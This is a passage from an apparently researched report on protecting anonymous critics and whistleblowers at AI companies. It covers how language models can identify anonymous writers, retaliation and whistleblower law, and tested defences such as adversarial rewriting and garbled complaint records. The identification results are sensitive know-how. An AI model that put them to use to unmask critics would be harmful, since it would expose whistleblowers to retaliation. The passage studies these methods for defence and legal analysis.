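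In a group letter, the named signatories add credibility, and the unnamed ones show that current staff share the concern. The letter also makes the unnamed signatories hard to identify. If an employer correctly guesses that four of them belong to a team of 40, picking a member of that team at random would be right 10% of the time. In the cost model's example, that chance is too low to make retaliation worthwhile, even for a retaliator who loses nothing by punishing the wrong person.

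### What each reporting route exposes

Nobody has measured how often each reporting route leads to identification. The table is inferred from the experiments and cases in earlier sections, and it applies to people who do not give their name to the employer or the public.

| Route | Who holds the text | Who holds the identity | Searches that could reach the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | The employer, usually in full | The people handling the case, or nobody if the report is anonymous | Style, content matching and access logs |
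| Regulator | The regulator; the employer may see only its questions | The regulator, unless the report is anonymous | Content matching and access logs; style if the employer obtains the text |
| Journalist | The journalist; the public sees what is printed | The journalist and perhaps an editor | Content matching and access logs; style if the article quotes at length |
| Pseudonymous post | Everyone | The platform may hold sign-up and connection records | All three, and comparison with the author's other posts |
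| Group letter | Everyone | The organizers and perhaps other signatories | Style is weak; content matching and access logs help only if the letter contains internal facts |

An internal hotline keeps the report from outsiders but gives its full text to the employer, the organization most able to punish the author. The employer also has years of emails from every suspect, so it can compare the report with their writing more easily than the recipient of any other kind of disclosure could. An anonymous reporter who answers an investigator's questions also supplies more clues to their identity, as Li's scientists did in their interviews.

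A regulator can keep a complaint's text from the employer, but its questions may still reveal who wrote it. A request for all safety records could follow a complaint from almost anyone, but if the regulator asks about one test on one date, the employer can look up who knew about it. Narrow questions are also the most likely to uncover the problem.

Journalists can remove most of a source's style by paraphrasing, but they still have to print the facts that make the story newsworthy. The method OpenAI reportedly uses starts from those facts.

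Anyone can search the full text of a pseudonymous post for as long as it stays online or somebody keeps a copy. Claude Fable 5.2 identified few commenters whose accounts it did not know, so a new account with little history offers some protection, though less with every post. The author could rewrite the text to disguise its style, but this would not change the facts it discloses or the access logs.

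A group letter is safer mainly because it can make general claims. A demand for better whistleblower protection doesn't have to draw on any internal file, but a letter describing a particular failed test would lose this advantage. Several people may also have edited the letter, so its style may not closely match any one writer's. Each unnamed signatory still depends on the discretion of whoever verified their employment, and drafting the letter on a company laptop would leave the employer a record.

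These routes become riskier in combination. Four of AIWI's six named whistleblowers started with an internal complaint. If an insider complains internally under their own name and later talks anonymously to a reporter, the employer can look up who had complained about the matter. Suppose six employees had. If one of them is the source, picking one at random would be right 17% of the time. If the source is a seventh person who heard about the complaint, the employer would still have a list of six suspects, all of them innocent.

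### Fear of retaliation and the advice to insiders

The Signals Network, a support organization that works with AIWI, says that many insiders choose anonymity because they fear retaliation. It advises insiders to see a lawyer as early as possible, whether or not they plan to give their names.

The most detailed account of such fear is *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide by a co-founder of More Light, a nonprofit that supports people who hold AI companies to account. The writer says the leader of an AI lab threatened them by talking about what other people might do out of love for the company. Several large law firms then turned the writer down because an executive from the lab had already consulted them, creating a conflict of interest. The account is better evidence of what insiders fear than of what labs do, because the guide does not name the lab and nobody else has confirmed the story.

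The guide advises getting written confirmation that a law firm has no conflict of interest before sharing details, and agreeing in writing with journalists on how they will describe a source. It warns that journalists can keep a name secret but cannot stop others from working it out from context or by elimination. It recommends Signal for sensitive conversations. Signal protects messages in transit, but OpenAI asked its three researchers to show their Signal chats when it investigated them.

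The guide also advises insiders to share evidence with a lawyer and leave copies with trusted people, so that it cannot disappear with one person. Sharing it makes anonymity harder to keep. If eight people know, and each has a 2% chance of letting something slip, the chance that at least one of them will is about 15%. The guide's writer gave an encrypted archive to some people and its password to others, so that no recipient could read it alone.

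AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders clarify a concern anonymously. AIWI also connects them with lawyers who work for free and lists organizations that give grants for legal costs. An early question to an outside adviser may reveal less than a formal complaint, since an insider can often ask whether something is a problem without naming the project. Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin has invited current and former AI company employees to give the New York City Council information "either on the record or confidentially".

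AIWI could collect only published disclosures, so its list does not show how many insiders kept concerns to themselves. An Institute of Business Ethics survey of workers in general found that 36% of those who knew of misconduct did not report it, but AI staff may be more or less willing to speak up. A rise in anonymous disclosures could mean that more people are willing to speak or that fewer are willing to be named. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai as of late 2025. Employees there may have had nothing to report, or they may have lacked a safe way to report it.

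## Laws on retaliation and on unmasking anonymous speakers

Insiders who give up or lose their anonymity have to rely on the law for protection. In the cost model, a law can deter a retaliator by punishing the reprisal, which raises *K*, or the search for the critic, which raises *c*. British regulators punished a search when they fined Barclays' chief executive for trying to identify a critic, although the search failed, but they relied on general conduct rules for bankers. Laws written for whistleblowers mainly address reprisals.

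### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet that threshold that month. There are probably more now.

The strongest protection goes to "covered employees". The statutory definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, limit that group to staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court may have to decide whether this includes everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Other employees can rely on the older section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, but only if they report a violation of the law. Neither statute protects contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test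 models.

Covered employees are also protected when they report a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking, as long as it comes from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Reports of dangers outside this definition are protected only if the company is also breaking a law.

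Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention reporters, the public or outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his communication with METR, as he says, the section would not obviously help him, because METR is a private nonprofit.

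Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The reporter receives monthly updates, and officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except those that accuse them. This keeps managers from burying a complaint. However, LawAI expects that companies will often be able to de-anonymize such reports, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. It also notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying.

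An employee who sues must first show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

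SB 53 leaves California's general penalty for retaliation at a small fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The hypothetical company in the cost model expects to gain $5,000 from acting on a name that is 90% likely to be right, so the fine alone would deter it only if it had at least a 50% chance of paying. Damages are a larger threat, but only to a company that expects to lose in court.

A colleague whom the company wrongly suspects of making a report has less protection under SB 53 than under the older Section 1102.5. Section 1102.5, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), also forbids retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* describes an appeals court ruling that extended protection to employees whom an employer wrongly suspects. SB 53's ban covers retaliation against an employee "for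 disclosing" and has no similar phrase about the employer's belief. If the original report concerned a catastrophic but lawful danger, the wrongly suspected colleague might therefore have no claim under either law.

### The European directive and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, protection against retaliation did not apply automatically to such reports until 2 August 2026. Some member states may be late in implementing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

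The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. But AIWI says the protection depends on a contract governed by EU law, which would exclude most employees of the American labs.

A report must concern a breach of EU law that has occurred or is very likely to occur, though a reasonable suspicion is enough. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed parts of the Act. A report about a duty that does not apply yet may not describe a breach.

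A whistleblower can go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* provides an anonymous inbox through which the Commission's AI Office can ask follow-up questions. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public only if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to lead to a remedy.

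Unlike SB 53, the directive restricts what an employer may do with a report. Article 16 forbids disclosing the reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorized staff without the reporter's consent, and the ban covers any other information from which the identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced". The experiments on anonymized interviews suggest that the text of many reports contains such information. A compliance officer who forwards a report to the chief executive, or pastes it into a chatbot run by another company, could therefore breach the duty even without knowing who wrote the report.

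EU law does not expressly forbid employers from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Member states must penalise breaches of confidentiality and attempts to hinder reporting, and a court might treat a search for the whistleblower as hindering reporting. The confidentiality duty appears in a chapter on internal and external reports, so it probably does not restrict a company that uses a published news article to identify the article's source. Penalties vary by country because each member state sets its own.

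The directive's rule on proof is more favourable to employees than California's. Employees need only show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. Under Article 21, "it shall be presumed that the detriment was made in retaliation", and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for the detriment. Anonymous reporters keep this protection if somebody later identifies them.

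### Federal law in the United States and the bills before Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food processing. A few states, including New York and Illinois, protect employees who report a danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

Securities rules partly cover AI companies. Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the current SEC has given less priority to enforcing this rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to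 retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Neither provision helps an employee who tells a member of Congress that a lawful model is dangerous.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

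In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but object to its wording. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could defeat a claim by pointing to almost any response. It would also leave out staff of outside evaluators who test a lab's models through a partnership rather than their own contract. The bill contains no fine, but an employer that lost would have to reinstate the employee and pay double back pay, legal costs and other compensation.

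In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment was still pending when they wrote in August. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has its own section on retaliation (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which could put SB 53's protections at risk.

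| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Main remedy or penalty | Ban on searching for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Damages, legal fees, court orders | None |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees, including wrongly suspected ones | Violations of any law | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages | None |
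| EU directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and others with a work link | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Full compensation and national penalties | Not express, but limits who may see a report |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | SEC enforcement | Not express, but bans impeding a report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations and specific dangers involving AI | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |

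### Contracts that silence former employees

A contract can silence insiders before they say anything that might provoke retaliation. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The secrecy clause kept the practice hidden until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, declined to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

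Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May. OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had signed it, unless the clause was mutual. By one estimate, more than 500 people had signed, but only five had publicly confirmed their release when AIWI compiled its account. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July that the agreements broke federal rules, and the SEC has announced no action. Anthropic had used similar terms in severance agreements. It also removed them and promised not to enforce the old ones.

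OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the policy's promises are legally binding, and finds it unclear whether the people who handle complaints are independent of the legal department and executives. A company can also change its own policy, whereas SB 53 forbids any contract that prevents a protected disclosure.

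Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in force, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the one he signed when he joined. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. An employee who tells a reporter about a dangerous but legal practice can therefore face a lawsuit. One reason for the limit is that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff.

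### How courts protect anonymous speakers

Whistleblower laws do little to protect a customer or blogger with no work connection to the company. In the United States, these critics rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech. A company that wants a platform to name a user usually has to sue an unknown "John Doe" and then seek a subpoena, a legal demand for the platform's sign-up and connection records. Courts have developed tests to stop companies from suing merely to learn a name.

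The best-known test for unmasking anonymous speakers comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 decision by a New Jersey appeals court. Dendrite, which sold software to drug companies, wanted to identify someone who had criticised its accounting on a Yahoo message board. The court held that a company must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements it objects to, and produce evidence for every element of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the company's need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

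Delaware's supreme court in 2005 and a California appeals court in 2008 also required evidence but left out the final weighing of interests. The US Supreme Court has not chosen between the tests, so a critic's protection depends partly on where the company sues.

In the cost model, this procedure raises *c* through lawyers' fees and months of delay. It also lowers *n*, the chance of getting a name, because a company should not get the name if it has no plausible legal claim, as when a review is angry but truthful. The critic also learns of the attempt while there is still time to fight it.

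These protections do not apply when a company asks a language model who wrote the same review. The First Amendment restricts governments and courts, and does not stop a private company from reading public posts and guessing. The speaker gets no notice, the company needs no evidence of harm, and no judge weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the company's claim. The *Dendrite* test protects the platform's records, but a company that can get the name without those records does not need them.

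A company can also act on a guess about who runs an anonymous account by suing that person by name. It then does not need to unmask anyone, so the *Dendrite* test does not apply, and the defendant may have to answer questions about the account under oath. If the guess is wrong, the company has sued an innocent person who has little way to prove their innocence, and it may have to pay that person's legal costs.

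### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 show how a company can seek information about its critics through the courts, without using AI. The company was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. It sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and was campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

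Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said the subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin considered this an attempt to intimidate critics while the legislature was debating an AI safety bill. The head of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

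Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money, but it fits the request for messages with former employees much less well, because those messages could have identified insiders who had spoken to the groups in confidence. Still, the recipients knew what OpenAI wanted, could object and could tell the public. Calvin said he did not hand over the documents. Using a language model to search the nonprofits' publications and work out which insiders had helped them would have given the nonprofits no such opportunity.

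### What data protection law adds

European data protection law does apply to a guess at an anonymous writer's identity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Under its recitals, cost, time and available technology all count in deciding which means are likely. As language models make identification cheaper, more pseudonymous writing should therefore fall under the regulation.

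A company that wants to identify a critic needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the critic's rights. An employer could make that argument for a stolen trade secret, but it would be harder for an anonymous safety report, because the whistleblower directive requires the employer to keep the reporter's identity confidential. The company must normally also tell people within a month that it has collected data about them, unless telling them would seriously impair the purpose of collecting it. People can request a copy of the data a company holds on them, which could include a model's conclusion that they wrote a post.

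The regulation's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine could add far more to *c* than the few dollars a search costs, and it can apply even if the company never punishes anyone. Violations are hard to detect, because few people would think to ask for data from a search they know nothing about. The regulation also exempts purely personal activity, so it might not cover a lone harasser who is only searching, though it probably would once the harasser published the name online.

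The United States has no equivalent federal law. California gives residents, including employees, the right to see personal information that larger businesses hold about them, but this right does not cover much of what people have made public themselves.

### Proving retaliation after a secret search

Reporting anonymously can protect an employee from dismissal, but it makes a retaliation claim harder to prove if the employee is dismissed anyway. Employees who reported under their own names can usually prove that the company knew about the report. Anonymous reporters have to admit that they wrote the report and show that the company had identified them as its author before dismissing them. The company can reply that the manager who dismissed them did not know who wrote it.

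A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that 10,000 employees of many companies report anonymously, that 100 of them (1%) lose their jobs within 90 days because a secret search identified them, and that companies dismiss 5% of staff a year for unrelated reasons. About 122 of the other 9,900 reporters would also lose their jobs within those 90 days. Only 45% of the 222 dismissals would be retaliation, so timing alone would not show that a report was more likely than not the cause. Under the EU directive, all 222 employees would benefit from the presumption of retaliation, and employers would have to give their reasons even for the 122 unrelated dismissals.

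California also has a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected complaints, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, but SB 53's text does not include it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend such a rule for all AI whistleblower laws. It would help most against employers that retaliate hastily, because an employer that quickly identifies the reporter can wait until the 90 days have passed.

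Even when a dismissal soon follows a complaint, it can be hard to tell whether it was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Her employer knew that she had objected, but an anonymous reporter claiming retaliation would also have to prove that the employer knew who had made the report.

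Larger penalties can partly make up for a low chance of being caught. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. If silencing a critic were worth $1 million to that company, a $10,000 fine would not deter it even if the company were certain to pay. With the other invented figures unchanged, a $50 million fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were about 1.8%.

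Compensation for retaliation depends partly on whether equity counts as pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity included and $480,000 to $620,000 without it. Existing laws do not explicitly include equity in back pay, so both organizations behind the guide want the statutory text to settle the question.

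An employee who reaches court may find better evidence than in the past. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company's records of what its staff asked a language model could include the question "who wrote this?", dated shortly before the dismissal. A manager who asked in person would have left no such record. But this evidence is available only if the company kept the log and the employee knows enough to ask for it.

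## Two tested protections: rewriting text and adding noise to reports

Retaliation law mostly helps critics after someone has identified and punished them. Researchers have tested two ways to protect people earlier. Critics can rewrite a text to remove clues to their identity before anyone else sees it, and organizations can collect complaints in a way that leaves doubt about who made each one. In the cost model, both measures lower *q*, the chance that a name is right, and good rewriting also lowers *n*, the chance that the search returns a name at all.

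### Using one model to check another's edits

The easiest way to disguise a text is to ask a language model to paraphrase it. A paraphrase changes the wording but usually keeps the facts, and those facts may identify the writer. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Either number reveals the writer's age, so removing only one does not hide it.

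In adversarial anonymization, a language model guesses the writer's traits from a text and explains which clues it used. It then deletes those clues or makes them vaguer. It repeats both steps using only the edited text, until it cannot guess any more traits or reaches a set number of rounds.

The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit profiles, looking at eight traits, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments. It still got 66.3% right after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names and similar details, and 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymization. Five rounds of GPT-4 editing without the guesses protected people less than two rounds with them. A model that only paraphrased gave little protection and damaged the text considerably.

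Many of the remaining correct guesses were vague. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%. Other guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who discusses lipstick is a woman.

Each round also removes some of the meaning. Fifty people rated how well edited texts preserved their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, and the commercial tool scored 0.47. Readability stayed at about 0.9 throughout, so a heavily edited text can read smoothly even when it has lost some of what the writer meant.

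### Hiding from a model that searches the web

A model that can't guess someone's age may still find their name online. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tested rewriting against three models with web search, using 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an earlier search had found the speaker. The study's own method, AURA, first has a model with web access look for details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those details and the eight traits, writes several replacements for the masked passages, and keeps the version that reveals the least.

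The table shows how many of the 53 people each model still identified. The last column gives the share of the original content that a separate model could recover, measured on 4,758 items, each pairing a fact about the speaker with a point the speaker made.

| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask names and similar details | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
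| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using a downloadable model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, probably because the detailed ones also told the model what to preserve. Random word replacement has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at its strictest setting the resulting text was not worth publishing.

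Most of AURA's privacy advantage came from looking for details specific to the speaker. Versions that masked only the eight traits left between three and 14 people identifiable. Even the version in the table left seven of the 53 people (13%) identifiable to one of the models. A source risking their job may find that too many. The results also don't guarantee protection against future models, and nobody can rewrite a published interview when a better model comes out.

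### Disguising a writing style

Rewriting can also hide the habits that stylometry measures. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that identifies who wrote a news article. The agent can list the features that revealed the author, which a model then uses to rewrite the article.

In one test, the agent had to decide whether a particular suspect had written an article, using up to 500 of the suspect's earlier articles for comparison. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when both are perfect. In this test, a score near 0.5 was no better than guessing. In the other test, the agent had no suspect and succeeded if the real author was among its top three names.

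| Text | One suspect (F1) | No suspect (author in top three) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Rewrite guided by the agent's list | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing prevented more than three-quarters of successful identifications when there was no suspect, but made little difference when there was one. An insider who paraphrases a complaint may therefore be fairly safe from strangers but still recognisable to an employer who has a suspect and years of that person's emails.

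The guided rewrite did much better, but the test favoured it because the same agent gave the advice and then tried to identify the author. The rewrite therefore targeted exactly the features that the agent used, and an employer's software might measure different ones.

### Facts that few people know

Rewriting can't protect a critic when the facts in a report reveal who wrote it. If 12 people at a company know that a particular safety test failed, an employer choosing among them at random has an 8% chance of picking the insider who wrote the report, whatever its wording. If the report says only that "a test failed this spring", and 150 people know of some such failure, the chance falls below 1%. But a regulator would then struggle to find the test, and the company could more easily deny the problem.

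Staab and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee against a searcher with background knowledge. Their eight traits are also a poor guide to what an insider should remove, since an employer already knows its employees' ages and occupations.

Rewriting a text can also lead a search to identify the wrong person. In Wen and Li's simulated interviews, the model sometimes gave another answer even when the right person appeared in the search results, and in 81.6% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. If rewriting causes such an error, the insider is safer, but a stranger or colleague may suffer instead.

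### The record left by the rewriting tool

Someone who pastes a confidential report into a commercial chatbot gives the provider a copy of the original, possibly linked to an account in their name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that if a user's sensitive conversations became relevant to a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that".

Some services offer to hide users by passing their requests to the provider without their names or internet addresses, but the provider still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether a provider could match such conversations to its known customers. They used real conversations whose users they could tell apart, and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous.

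The program linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of programmers who used AI coding tools, in groups of about 30. For general chatbot users, in groups of roughly 500 to 1,500, the figure was up to 10%. At that setting, the program also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not in the provider's records. Tools that rewrote users' messages hardly helped, because a single recognisable conversation was enough to identify someone.

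Running a model on one's own computer avoids sending the text to a provider. In the Reddit test, the downloadable Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4, but it is too large for most laptops. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), adversarial rewriting tends to destroy a text's usefulness when it runs on smaller local models. AURA's rewriting step also works with downloadable models, but its initial search for identifying details uses the web. An insider who used it on an unpublished report could leave a trail of searches about the report's contents.

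### Recording complaints that nobody made

In the second protection, garbling, an organization randomly changes some of the answers in its complaint records, so that no single record proves what a person said.

The argument for adding noise to reports comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019). In the paper's model, an authority wants to act against a misbehaving manager but depends on a worker for information. The manager can threaten to punish the worker if the authority ever steps in. If the authority steps in only after a complaint, its arrival proves that the worker complained. A worker who believes the threat therefore stays silent, and an authority that responds too faithfully to complaints stops receiving them.

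The authority can weaken a manager's threat to retaliate by sometimes acting when nobody has complained and sometimes not acting when somebody has, so that its action no longer proves a worker complained. If the manager punishes the worker anyway, the worker has less reason to stay silent, because silent workers may be punished too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 100 workers whether their supervisor has harassed them, and 10 want to say yes. The system records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 0.2. It therefore records about 28 complaints: 10 real ones and about 18 false ones from the 90 workers who said no. Each recorded complaint has about a 36% chance of being real.

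The company can still work out the total. If *T* is the true number of complaints, the expected number on record is

Recorded = T + 0.2 × (100 − T) = 20 + 0.8 × T

which gives T = (28 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = 10.

The hypothetical company in the cost model needs a precision of at least 73% before punishing anyone. At 36%, it would lose an average of about $11,300 on each worker it punished. Much less noise would also deter it, since changing one "no" in 20 to "yes" lowers the precision to 69%.

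A supervisor who loses nothing by punishing the wrong person has a threshold of only 20%, so 36% precision is still enough for them to retaliate. To deter that supervisor, the system would have to change about 45% of the "no" answers. With less noise than that, the 18 workers who never complained are in danger too. Garbling also protects nobody if the supervisor doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it, because retaliators act on the precision they think they have.

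Other evidence weakens the protection. A recorded "yes" multiplies the odds that a worker complained by five. If a manager already thought there was a 50% chance that a worker had complained, seeing that worker's name on the list would raise it to 83%, above the company's threshold. A recorded "no" is always true, so a manager could also use the list to rule out 72 of the 100 workers.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

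Garbling was partly inspired by an old survey technique in which people randomise their own answers to sensitive questions, for example by tossing a coin. Many people refuse to give a false "yes", so Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, had the survey system record the false "yes" answers instead, which they call hard garbling.

Working with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, the researchers surveyed 2,245 of its workers by telephone about their direct supervisors. They randomly assigned workers to answer directly or with hard garbling. Some interviewers also spent extra time building trust, and some did not ask for the supervisor's name. The shares in the table come from the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023). The garbled shares are corrected for the complaints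 that the system added.

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Asked directly | With hard garbling | Increase estimated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 13.6% | 46% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 288% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 269% |

The increases in the last column come from a separate statistical analysis, so they do not exactly match the shares. By either measure, workers reported physical and sexual harassment roughly four times as often once the record could no longer prove that they had reported it.

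The other measures had much smaller effects. Building trust had no significant effect overall and may have made men less willing to report, possibly because the interviewers were women. Leaving out the supervisor's name did not significantly increase reporting overall, and it prevented the researchers from seeing how harassment was distributed across teams.

The researchers estimate that 40% of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. A company that waits for two complaints before acting would therefore miss most cases.

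The workers could not prove what had happened to them, so the study can't show that every additional report was true. Garbling also makes it safer to accuse someone falsely. The researchers nevertheless think their figures understate harassment, because some victims probably still kept quiet.

The experiment measured whether people were willing to report but did not test whether garbling prevents retaliation. The researchers promised everyone confidentiality and describe the actual risk of a leak as extremely low. It is unclear whether workers would trust the method as much if their employer used it every year.

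Noise also limits what a company can do about a complaint. The researchers suggest sending the supervisor on a training course, reviewing their conduct more thoroughly or moving the worker to another team. Dismissing a supervisor would require an investigation, which would involve asking people what happened.

### Can garbling protect a safety disclosure?

Workers can answer a harassment survey question with yes or no, so a system can add noise by changing some "no" answers to "yes". But a report about a dangerous AI model is useful because it describes which test failed, who knew and what they did next, and changing answers can't produce a believable account of this kind for a worker who reported nothing. A language model could invent such accounts, but the company could check each one against its own records and pick out the true one. The invented accounts would also waste investigators'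 time.

Garbling could still help at an earlier stage. Suppose an AI lab regularly asks its 60 safety staff whether they have seen anyone withhold a test result from the people deciding on a release. Six want to say yes, and the system changes a fifth of the other answers to yes. It records about 17 yes answers, and the board can estimate that six are real. The board could then commission a review of all recent tests without knowing who had said yes.

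Chance is a serious problem in such a small group. Even if nobody had said yes, the system would record 17 or more complaints about 8% of the time. The system can largely solve this by counting how many answers it changes, as the Bangladeshi survey did, without revealing whose.

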